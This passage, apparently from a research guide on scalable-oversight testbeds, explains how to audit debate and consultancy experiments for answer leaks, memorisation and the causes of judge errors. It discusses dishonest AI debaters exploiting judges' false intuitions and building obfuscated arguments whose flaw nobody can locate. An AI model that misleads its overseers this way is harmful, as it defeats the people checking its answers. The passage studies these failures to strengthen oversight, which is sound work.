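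A distractor that passes these checks should stay even if debate leads more judges to choose it. When informed judges reject an answer but judges of a debate accept it, the debater defending the wrong answer has persuaded them, which is the failure the testbed is meant to detect.

### Judging one proposed answer

In some testbeds, including several of the FindTheFlaws datasets, the judge sees a single proposed solution and accepts or rejects it. A flawed solution is then the distractor, and its choice share is the percentage of judges who accept it. Suppose weaker and stronger judges both accept correct solutions about 80% of the time, but 70% of the weaker judges and only 30% of the stronger ones accept a certain flawed proof. That proof works as a distractor should. If 70% of both groups accept it, the flaw may be too subtle for these judges, or it may not be a flaw. The test needs correct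 solutions too, because without them the stronger judges' low acceptance rate might only mean that they reject nearly everything.

Real model errors are especially suited to this format. Pairing them with the right answer can make them much easier to reject. Underwood and colleagues took answers that their scoring had rated as poor and showed each one to the model that had written it, next to an authentic answer from the period. All the reasoning models they tested usually preferred the authentic answer, with accuracies between 71% and 84%. Although these models had failed to write a good answer, they would start from a high naive baseline as judges of a two-option item.

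Underwood and colleagues raise the possibility that historical prose is unusually hard to imitate, and that imitations of it are unusually easy to criticise. In mathematics, a wrong proof might be just as convincing beside a correct one as it is alone. A supervisor who receives one answer from one model has no authentic version to compare it with, so a testbed that always supplies one may make supervision look easier than it is. Researchers can measure this effect by showing one group of judges flawed solutions alone and another group the same solutions beside correct ones.

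## Checking whether the answer can be guessed from the options

A tempting distractor doesn't help if the wording of the options reveals the key. Suppose the Orley item offered "A fever" and "He notices that a cough on the radio repeats every forty seconds and concludes that the distress call is a recording". A judge who knows nothing about the story would probably choose the second option, because question writers tend to put more effort into the correct answer. The difference in detail is an option artifact, a feature of the options that lets a judge identify the key without the knowledge the item should require.

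### The cues and where they come from

Educational researchers call the skill of using such features "test-wiseness". *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) traces the idea to work by Millman and colleagues in 1965. The table shows how the main cues might appear in the Orley item.

| Cue | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Length | The key has twenty words and the distractor has two |
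| Specificity | The key mentions a cough that repeats every forty seconds, and the distractor mentions only "danger" |
| Hedging | The key contains "he suspects", and the distractor contains "certainly" |
| Grammar | The question ends with "because he thinks the call is a", and only "lure" fits |
| Overlap with the question | The question mentions a distress call, and only the key repeats the phrase |
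| Odd one out | Three options describe ways the colonists died, and one describes a trap |
| Position | The key comes first in 70 of the testbed's 100 items |
| Memory | A model judge met the story and its questions during training |

Cutting an item to two options removes the odd one out, since neither of two options can be the exception. The other cues survive.

Test designers have rules against most of these cues. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 benchmarks for 19 question-writing flaws listed by Tarrant and colleagues (2006). Questions from student exams broke fewer of the rules than questions written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. But many of the rules concern clarity, and breaking them makes a question harder. Averaged over the benchmarks, ten models scored 75% on questions with two or more flaws and 84% on the rest.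 A checklist therefore can't replace a direct test of whether judges can guess the correct answer from the options.

### The options without the question

The first test is to hide the question and ask a strong model to choose between the options. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* replaces every word of the question with a placeholder, which keeps the prompt's layout the same. The model should ideally be at least as capable as the debaters, since the debaters may notice cues that the judge misses.

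Language models have been good at guessing answers from the options alone for some time. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), models that saw only the options significantly beat always guessing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark for which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the distractors. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 newer models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. With only the options, all of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC's school science questions. Letting the models reason first improved their scores in 15 of 36 cases with the options alone and in 25 of 36 with the full question.

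For 100 two-option items, chance is 50% and the standard error is 5 points, so a score above about 60% suggests that some answers in the set can be guessed from the options. Identifying those items takes more models. If three models guess independently, all three will choose the key on about 12 of 100 sound items. With ten models, nine or more will choose the key on only about one. Real models tend to favor the same options, so they will agree more often than this, but on sound items they should agree on the distractor about as often as on the key. If all ten choose the key on 18 items and the distractor on 6, roughly 12 items probably give away the answer. An editor should reread all 18 and fix the wording where a cue is visible.

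### The question and options without the story

In a testbed with a hidden text, the second test is the naive baseline. If unaided judges reliably score above 50%, they can answer some of the questions without the story. Where nothing is hidden, a high score may only mean that the judge knows the subject. QuALITY is a good example, because several published figures for it seem to conflict.

| Who or what chose | Information available | Options | Result |
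|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks the option with most word overlap with the story | Options and story | 4 | 26.6% correct |
| Best trained model, all questions | Question and options | 4 | 43.3% correct |
| Best trained model, hard questions | Question and options | 4 | 38.2% correct |
| Model judge in Khan and colleagues' study | Question and options | 2 | 48% correct |
| People in Khan and colleagues' study | Question and options | 2 | 60% correct |
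| People in Michael and colleagues' study | Question and options | 2 | Opening probability of 45–55% in 91% of debates |

Trained models that saw the question and options but no story scored well above chance, even on the hard questions. These results are the relevant ones for a judge without the story. The 26.6% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it comes from Pang and colleagues' measurement of what fraction of each option's words appear in the story, which such a judge couldn't make. It shows that the key can't be found by matching words against the text, but the options could still contain other cues.

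A rough calculation connects the trained model's 38.2% with the 60% for people. Suppose the model knows the answer to a share k of the hard questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With four options,

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.382, so k ≈ 0.18.

With two options, the same model would score 0.18 + 0.82/2, or about 59%. This estimate is probably a little high, because the distractor that researchers keep is usually the strongest. Still, 60% seems to be an ordinary result for these questions.

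The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 24 questions, even though Khan and colleagues collected 480 judgements on them. If the share of people who were right varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be 25/√24, or about 5 points, and the true figure could be from 50% to 70%. The model judge's 48% comes from 47 questions, so the gap between people and the model could also be due to chance.

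The opening probabilities measure judges' confidence, which can be near 50% even when their accuracy is higher. Beyond the 91% of debates in the table, Michael and colleagues report that 6% had an opening probability between 35% and 65%. If these probabilities were perfectly calibrated, judges forced to choose at that point could have been right at most about 57% of the time (0.91 × 55% + 0.06 × 65% + 0.03 × 100%). Underconfident judges could have done better. Michael and colleagues scored only the final probability, so judges had no reason to misreport their opening view but also little reason to study the options closely. Khan and colleagues' judges had to pick a side and report at least 55% confidence in it.

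All the figures can therefore be consistent. Near-even priors suggest that judges start out undecided, but a forced choice on the actual items is a better test for leaks. With 20 judges per item, 16 or more will choose the key by chance on fewer than one in 100 sound items. An item that reaches that threshold needs a less obvious key or a better distractor, followed by a new baseline from new judges.

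### A classifier trained on the options

People and prompted models may miss a cue that a judge could learn after seeing many items. The third test looks for such cues with a program that uses only surface features, such as length, hedging words, word overlap with the question and position. The simplest program applies a fixed rule and needs no training. For example, if always choosing the longer option gives 65% on 100 items, there is a length cue. To test combinations of features, the researcher can train a classifier on half the items and test it on the other half. With only 50 items left for testing, the standard error is 7 points, so it is better to train on the larger benchmark that the items came from. Questions by one writer should stay on the same side of the split, or the classifier may only learn that writer's habits. A second run that mixes the writers shows whether those habits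 are a cue.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the correct answer from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). This is a more powerful test than counting words because the model can use the options' meaning as well as their surface features.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
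|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is the closest to a debate testbed. TruthfulQA released a two-option version after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original, but the trained Qwen model still scored 83% on the new version from the options alone. MMLU-Pro adds machine-written distractors to MMLU questions. The same model scored 23% on it before training, so prompting alone would have revealed much less of the problem.

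Filtering out items that can be guessed from their options may not remove the cues. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options did worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better. Deleting the items that a rule gets right can reverse the cue. If the longer option is the key in 65 of 100 items and the researcher deletes all 65, the shorter option will be right in every remaining item. Deleting 30 of the 65 at random would leave 35 of each kind. Lengthening some distractors would also remove the cue, without losing any items.

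Human editors can't see some cues. Zotos and colleagues tested whether the key is usually the option that large bodies of text discuss most, such as Paris in a question that also offers Tallinn and Antananarivo. For each question, they retrieved passages that resembled the combined options, matched each passage to the closest option and chose the option with the most passages. On sets of factual science questions, this method scored up to 9.0% above random guessing when the passages came from Wikipedia. Distractors written by language models often showed a similar pattern to those written by experts. A term's frequency in the texts did not necessarily match how recognisable people found it, so a model judge might exploit this cue where a human judge couldn't. An editor can reduce the cue by choosing distractors about as well known as the key.

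### Exploiting a flaw or working out the question

Researchers disagree about what these scores show. Chandak and colleagues treat success without the question as evidence of a shortcut, since a model can't be answering a question it has never seen. Balepur and colleagues object, in their study of reasoning models, that a model can often work out the question from the options. For example, if three options are fossil fuels and the fourth is solar power, the question is probably about renewable energy, and answering it takes some knowledge of the subject.

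To find out how often this happens, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces from three models that had seen only the options of ARC questions. In some traces, the model relied on shallow cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. *BenchMarker* builds on this by counting an item as having a shortcut only if models choose the correct answer without inferring the question. On TruthfulQA, models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% met this stricter definition.

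The fall from 83% to 6% probably overstates how much of the success is legitimate. The search in *BenchMarker* found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that remembers an item could reconstruct its question without any reasoning. In their earlier study, Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such leakage, although none of the inferred questions matched an original exactly. A written trace may also leave out what determined the choice. The trained classifier, by contrast, may overstate how much models rely on shortcuts. It shows that something in the options predicts the key, but Chandak and colleagues accept that a model given the full question may not use that information. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which audits a benchmark for models that handle images, treats its measure as the combined effect of language priors, option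 statistics and contamination, and doesn't separate them.

When an oversight testbed hides a story from the judge, much of this dispute doesn't matter. A judge may reason sensibly that a science fiction writer would find a false distress call more interesting than a fever, but if the judge finds the key that way, the item no longer creates the knowledge gap the experiment needs. When nothing is hidden, it matters how the judge reached the answer. Rejecting an option because it contradicts known physics is good judging, and a supervisor could do the same in real use. Choosing the longer option works only because of how somebody wrote the test. Items that judges can guess through good judging can stay, with their true naive baseline on record, but items that they can guess from cues like length need rewriting.

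### New order and new wording

Swapping the order of the options shows whether a judge is choosing an answer or a position. A judge who always picks the first option scores 50% if the correct answer comes first in half the items, and 70% if it comes first in 70 of 100. Khan and colleagues therefore had model judges assess each debate in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident. People showed little position bias when judging debates but more when they saw only the question and options, presumably because they had no other information to use.

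If a judge's choice changes when the options are reordered, the fault usually lies with the judge, and the item can stay. The researcher should put the correct answer first in exactly half the items, run model judges in both orders, and randomise the order for human judges. A model's guess from the options alone should count as a sign that they leak the answer only if the model picks the correct option both when it is listed first and when it is listed second.

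Rewording an option can test whether a suspected cue lets models guess the answer without seeing the question. One ARC question asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues changed the engine to a gas stove, the model switched to the glass bottle. If models stop guessing correctly after a change like this, the new version should replace the old one. If they still choose the correct option, they may be relying on its meaning or on memory.

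Rewording can also introduce new flaws. When *BenchMarker* had three models fix the flaws in TruthfulQA items, the share with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but between 56% and 68% of the items gained a new flaw. *BenchMarker* also reports an MMLU-Pro question about how an atomic number changes, where the key is "zero" and a machine-written distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. An expert should recheck the key and distractor after every edit, and new judges should measure the difficulty again.

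*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* looks for ambiguous or wrongly keyed items by replacing the distractors with unrelated city names. This should make the keyed answer obvious, so the paper flags items that models still get wrong. It treats a flag as a reason for human review, since the strange options may themselves cause the failure. It also measures how each model spreads its remaining probability among the options it didn't choose, but for individual items these values were almost uncorrelated between models. One model's answer probabilities are therefore weak evidence about how an item will work for another judge.

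### Items the judge has seen before

A model judge may pick the right answer because it was trained on the benchmark. Michael and colleagues raise this problem for QuALITY, whose science fiction stories are in the public domain and probably in the training data of many models. All their judges were people, so it didn't affect their results.

One check is to search the web for the question together with its answer. *BenchMarker* automates this with Google and GPT-5. Human searchers agreed with 86% of its flags, but they also found many items that it missed, so a clean result is only weak evidence that an item isn't online. A flag also doesn't prove that a model remembers the item. Ten models averaged 85% on MMLU items found online and 75% on the others, but on eight of the 12 benchmarks they did slightly worse on the items found online.

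A more direct check is to write new questions in the same style about unpublished stories and compare the judge's naive accuracy on the two sets. If it scores 65% on the public items and 50% on the new ones, memory is a likely reason, though the public items might also have more obvious correct answers. Running the options-only classifier on both sets would help separate these explanations. The naive baseline can miss memory that only a debate triggers. A model might not recognise the Orley story from a single question but recall the ending after reading two quoted passages. The researcher can give the judge the quotations without the arguments and ask it to name the story or continue the text. If it can, that story is unsuitable for that judge, although people who have never read the story can still judge the item.

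Human judges may also remember plot details revealed in an earlier debate. For this reason, both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues prevented their judges from seeing a second question about the same story.

### How a leak distorts a debate

A leak that unaided judges notice raises the naive baseline and leaves less room for a protocol to help, as a weak distractor does. A leak they miss can do more harm, because the debaters may point it out. For example, the debater defending the lure could argue that nobody would have written such a detailed option unless it was the answer. This argument would have been relevant in Michael and colleagues' experiment, because they asked judges to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct and told everyone how the questions had been produced. When a supervisor checks a real AI system's answer, there is no question writer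 whose intentions could serve as a clue.

Suppose 20 of 100 items have such a leak, and unaided judges score 50% on leaky and sound items alike. Debate and consultancy both raise accuracy to 70% on the 80 sound items. On the leaky items, a debater points out the cue and judges score 95%, so debate scores 75% overall. In consultancy, a consultant assigned to the wrong answer has no reason to mention the cue. If accuracy on the leaky items is 95% when the consultant is assigned the right answer and 70% when assigned the wrong one, consultancy scores 72.5% overall. Debate appears 2.5 points better, although the two protocols do equally well on sound items. The naive baseline of 50% does not reveal the leak, so the audit needs strong models and trained classifiers as well as unaided judges.

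Dishonest debaters can use false cues too. In Michael and colleagues' analysis, a dishonest debater played to the judge's mistaken intuition in 29% of the wrong decisions in debates, and a dishonest consultant did so in 24% of those in consultancies. An oversight experiment should test some of this, since a real system might exploit the same intuitions, but it should not test arguments about how test questions are usually written. Researchers can forbid those arguments, search the transcripts for any that slip through, and report the difference between protocols both with and without the affected items.

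The debate can reveal the correct answer even when the options don't. Dishonest debaters in Michael and colleagues' study often took longer to write, so the software withheld each speech until both were ready. Khan and colleagues recommend giving both debaters the same instructions, partly because different prompts could make them behave differently and so show the judge which one is defending the correct answer.

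## Finding out what makes a question hard for the judge

A low score on an item with no leaks doesn't show why judges get it wrong. If only 55% of judges choose the lure after a debate about Orley, the debaters may never have quoted the decisive passage, or the judges may have read it and misunderstood it. A protocol may fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

### Answering a question and judging an answer

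Judging someone else's answer can be much easier or much harder than finding one. Splitting a large number into its prime factors can take a computer years, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. But a programmer who could write a short sorting program in ten minutes may need hours to find the bug in someone else's 2,000-line version. The difficulty of judging therefore depends on the proposed answer as well as the question.

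*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested how well five strong models solved coding or logic problems and how well they judged answers to them. Working alone, the models solved 60% to 74% of the problems. They judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. Each model was judging answers from a copy of itself, so accepting every answer would have scored roughly its solve rate. The higher judging scores mean that the models caught some of their own errors.

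A model's published solve rate on a set of questions is a poor estimate of how hard those questions are for it to judge. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the weaker models in the study, solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles, but a judge that accepts or rejects answers at random can be right half the time. Researchers have to measure judges on the judging task.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught fewer wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the researchers had assigned them. Their explanation is that questions the consultant gets wrong are also harder than average for the judge. If so, a testbed that assigns wrong answers equally across all questions will make real mistakes look easier to catch than they are.

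### Five reasons for a wrong verdict

For each common reason that judges go wrong, a researcher can change one part of the experiment and see whether accuracy rises.

| Why the judge goes wrong | Example | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The judge has never read the Orley story | Give the judge the story |
| Missing expertise | The judge reads a surgical case without knowing what the symptoms imply | Use trained judges, with the same case and arguments |
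| Too much to check | One step in a 40-step proof is wrong | Mark five steps that include the wrong one, and mark five in correct proofs too |
| False prior belief | The judge is already sure of a false medical claim | Compare judges who do and don't hold the belief |
| Persuasive or obscure wrong argument | A debater hides a false claim in technical language | Keep the evidence, but replace the argument with a plain one for the same answer |

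Researchers should randomly assign new judges to the original and changed versions. If 60% are right after the debate about Orley and 93% are right with the full story, missing information is the likely problem. A third group could read the debate plus the passage about the repeating cough. If 90% of them are right, the debaters failed to bring out the decisive evidence. If only 62% are right, judges need more of the story to understand the passage.

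Testing one change at a time can miss causes that work together. Suppose lay judges assess a surgical item without seeing the patient's scan and are right 50% of the time. Lay judges who see the scan score 52%, and surgeons who don't see it score 55%, so neither change seems to matter much. Surgeons who see the scan might still score 90%. Where two causes are likely, the researcher needs to test all four groups.

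### Supplying the missing text

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study directly tested the effect of missing information. In three of its nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not: QuALITY, BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions), and a version of GPQA with an article explaining the answer. In the other six, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in every task, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

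When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than when answering directly. But all four judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also made no significant difference on the one task with images.

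Giving judges the article confirmed that they had mainly lacked information on the first three tasks, but it can't explain why debate helped so little on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and they proposed testing this by training models as debate judges. All the models in the study are now far behind the best available, so it is better evidence about the kinds of task than about how current judges would perform.

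### What went wrong in debates between people

Michael and colleagues compared 154 debates and 96 consultancies, all argued by people. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, a statistically significant difference. They estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was 92.5%, because some questions were arguable or had wrong answer keys. They then read every session that had ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, allowing several labels per session.

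| Problem in sessions with a wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side did not use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
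| Question was faulty or the key was plainly wrong | 13% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style won the judge over | 8% | 8% |

Missing information was the most common problem under both protocols, but the remedies differ. In consultancy, nobody else could supply the evidence that a dishonest consultant left out. In debate, the honest debater could have supplied it but often didn't, so more skilled debaters might help. The percentages come from only 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so one or two sessions would change them noticeably.

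The labels are also explanations after the fact. A judge who stopped after one round might still have been wrong after three. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one or after a judge changes their mind. Applying that rule to a random half of the debates would show how many errors it prevents.

Their comparison of human and AI consultants gives better evidence about persuasive wrong arguments. When a person argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, more often than when it argued for the right one (74%). GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges could often tell they were wrong. The researchers added the AI consultants partway through the study and the participants changed over time, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Still, measuring these items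 only with GPT-4 as the consultant would have made them look much easier to judge than they were when a skilled person argued for the wrong answer.

### When the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject it. One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, wrote and defended the answer. In debate, another copy acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The consultancy baseline had no critic. The gains below are in macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

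| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself in consultancy | Judge checked for itself in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

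Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge beyond the margin of error, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection without testing it. (The checking rates come from reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.)

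*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an example of each outcome. One coding problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program treated a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic explained the correct minimum and gave a failing case with three nodes and a sum of 3, which is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through the case and rejected the program.

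In the failed example, a program gave the wrong output when n was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program contained no such case. The check was short and the judge had the information it needed, but it did the check incorrectly.

The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the coding problems, so the results can't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from general differences in capability. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so it is unclear whether either would be enough alone. The larger Qwen pair's gain also depended on the prompt, falling from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions.

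A testbed could separate the two conditions by using a good critic throughout and varying what the judge does. One group of judges would decide as usual, and another would be required to trace the critic's counterexample through the program first. If only the second group improved, failure to check would be the cause. The experiment would work with a single opening criticism, because later rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairs.

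### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong opinions about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a topic on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 factual claims with help from GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

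Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%, so debate's advantage over consultancy was much larger for the mainstream group. However, this difference between the groups could be due to chance, because the interaction between belief and protocol was not statistically significant in a model of the individual judgements (p = 0.13).

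Judges' general views were also a poor guide to their specific beliefs. Before hearing any argument, the mainstream group was right about 64% of the time and the sceptics about 61%. A researcher interested in false beliefs should therefore ask judges about the claim itself. Rahman and colleagues did this, and the judges' starting answers made a large difference in consultancy.

| Judge's starting answer | Final accuracy when the consultant argued for the truth | Final accuracy when the consultant argued for a falsehood |
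|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 49% |
| Wrong | 75% | 19% |

People who start with the right answer may also know more about the topic, which could explain part of this difference. To isolate the effect of the belief, the researcher could randomly give some judges a misleading article before the debate and tell them the truth afterwards. With model judges, the researcher can tell them what to believe, as Carro and colleagues did in some of their experiments.

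### When checking makes a judge more confident in a mistake

A judge can also pick up a false belief from the system being judged. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) gave 106 people two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, each with an answer from GPT-4. Participants knew these answers were usually but not always right. They then had about 20 minutes to research each question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

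Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Always agreeing with GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. Some participants said they took finding nothing to contradict an answer as support for it. The list may have been too weak to help. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

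Giving a judge a way to check claims is therefore a poor test of whether there was too much to check, because the judge also has to choose the right claim. Suppose a judge of the Orley debate can verify one statement and picks the fever side's claim that a colonist coughs over the radio. The claim is true, so the judge trusts that side and chooses the wrong answer. A better experiment would let some judges choose what to verify and have an expert choose for others. If only the expert's choices help, the judges' difficulty is in choosing which claims to verify.

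### One equation for judges, items and protocols

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. On the exam questions, each extra message a participant sent to the model was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. But people may also have talked longer about harder questions. To separate these explanations, the analysis has to account for which question each conversation was about.

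The one-parameter model from item response theory can be extended to do this. If P is the probability of a correct verdict, then

log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − b + d + g.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct verdict. It is 0 when P is 50%, 1 when P is 73% and 2 when P is 88%. On the right, θ is the judge's ability, b is the item's difficulty for an unaided judge, and d is the protocol's average effect. The item-by-protocol term, g, is how much more or less the protocol helps on this item than on average. For unaided judges, d and g are both 0. For each protocol, g averages 0 over all the items.

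The invented items below are equally hard for an unaided judge of average ability (θ = 0).

| What would settle the question | Difficulty, b | Accuracy unaided | Average effect of debate, d | Item-by-protocol term, g | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short quotation | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Several passages read together | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| A forty-step deduction from scattered clues | 0 | 50% | 1.0 | −0.8 | 55% |

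Researchers can't predict where debate will help from difficulty alone. The average effect of debate depends on the mix of items, as it does with testbeds A and B, but here researchers couldn't determine the mix even if they measured the unaided score for each item.

Recchia and colleagues fitted a related model to the log-odds that each person gave to the correct answer. The standard deviation was 0.85 between items and 0.29 between people, so the choice of question mattered much more than who was judging. Some of the spread between items must come from GPT-4, which was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. The statistical model had no item-by-protocol term, so it can't show whether the research list helped on some questions and hurt on others. An average effect close to zero would be consistent with that, or with the list making little difference on any question.

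Estimating the term takes a lot of data. If 20 judges see an item unaided, 20 others see it after a debate and about half of each group are right, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is

√(1/(20 × 0.25) + 1/(20 × 0.25)) ≈ 0.63.

That is nearly as large as the 0.8 in the table. Reducing it to 0.2 would take 200 judges per group. Each item also needs several debates, as in any measurement of judges who read debates. With less data, the researcher can use a hierarchical model to estimate how much the terms vary overall, without claiming to know each item's value.

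### Predicting difficulty from features of the item

Another way to get more from limited data is to ask what the hard items have in common. In 1973 the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer published the linear logistic test model, which calculates an item's difficulty by adding up the effects of its features. *Logistic Knowledge Tracing* (2020) describes the idea behind it as several mental operations combining to make an item difficult. The basic formula is

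b = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Each x is a feature of the item, such as the number of steps to check, and each w is the amount that feature adds to the difficulty. The constant w₀ is the difficulty of an item with none of the features. The original model assumes that the features fully explain difficulty. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013) gives a more realistic version with a residual term for differences in difficulty between items that have the same features.

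Suppose a researcher codes 60 items and measures their difficulty for judges who have read a debate. In this example, b includes the effect of the debate. The fitted formula is

b = −2.0 + 0.2 × steps + 0.7 × quotation + 0.5 × specialist.

"Steps" is the number of inferences the judge must check. "Quotation" is 1 if a genuine quotation seems to support the distractor, and "specialist" is 1 if the item requires specialist knowledge. Each is 0 otherwise.

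| Item | Steps | Quotation | Specialist | Predicted difficulty | Predicted accuracy of an average judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question about a plot | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 83% |
| Orley | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 71% |
| Surgical case | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 45% |

The Orley item differs from the simple question only in the coughing-colonist quotation, which lowers the predicted accuracy by 12 points. If 57% of average judges get the item right, its measured difficulty is −0.3, and the residual is 0.6. The residual may be due to chance, or the item may be hard for a reason the researcher didn't code, such as an ambiguous phrase in the lure.

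An item's features can predict its difficulty fairly well. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* cites a 1991 study of a reading test for teachers, in which sentence complexity, meaning and the demands on thinking and knowledge explained about 65% of the variance in difficulty. The errors for individual items are still large. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is √0.35, or about 0.6, so an item with a predicted accuracy of 50% could easily have a true accuracy between 36% and 64%. Such predictions are useful for choosing which items to pilot, but the pilot is still needed to measure how hard those items are.

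The method also works outside exams. *Bayesian item response models for citizen science ecological data* (2020) applies it to volunteers who identify animals in photographs, using features such as the camera, its location and the species. The equivalent features for oversight would be the subject, the kind of error and the length of the solution.

According to *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026), Fischer's model relies on features that researchers define by hand. At least two people should therefore code the items for these features separately, without knowing how judges performed. The measured difficulties also need to be reasonably precise. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), which predicts difficulty from the content of exam questions, excludes items with fewer than 200 responses. Few testbeds can collect that many responses per item, so the researcher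 should use only a handful of features and test the model on items that weren't used to fit it.

A feature that predicts difficulty may not cause it. If every long solution in a testbed is about surgery, the formula can't separate the effect of length from the effect of specialist knowledge. This problem is easier to solve with invented stories, because the researcher can write one version of the Orley story with the coughing colonist quotation and another without it. If accuracy on the two versions differs by about as much as the formula predicts, the quotation is part of what makes the item hard.

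The same features can predict the item-by-protocol term. For example, debate might help more when a short quotation supports the key and less with every extra step. The researcher would fit separate feature weights for each protocol and check whether they predict which new items benefit most from debate.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

None of these features covers a dishonest debater who makes an easy question hard on purpose. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, which they called obfuscated arguments, in *Debate update* (2020) after running debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which almost every step was true. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was, so the honest debater could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

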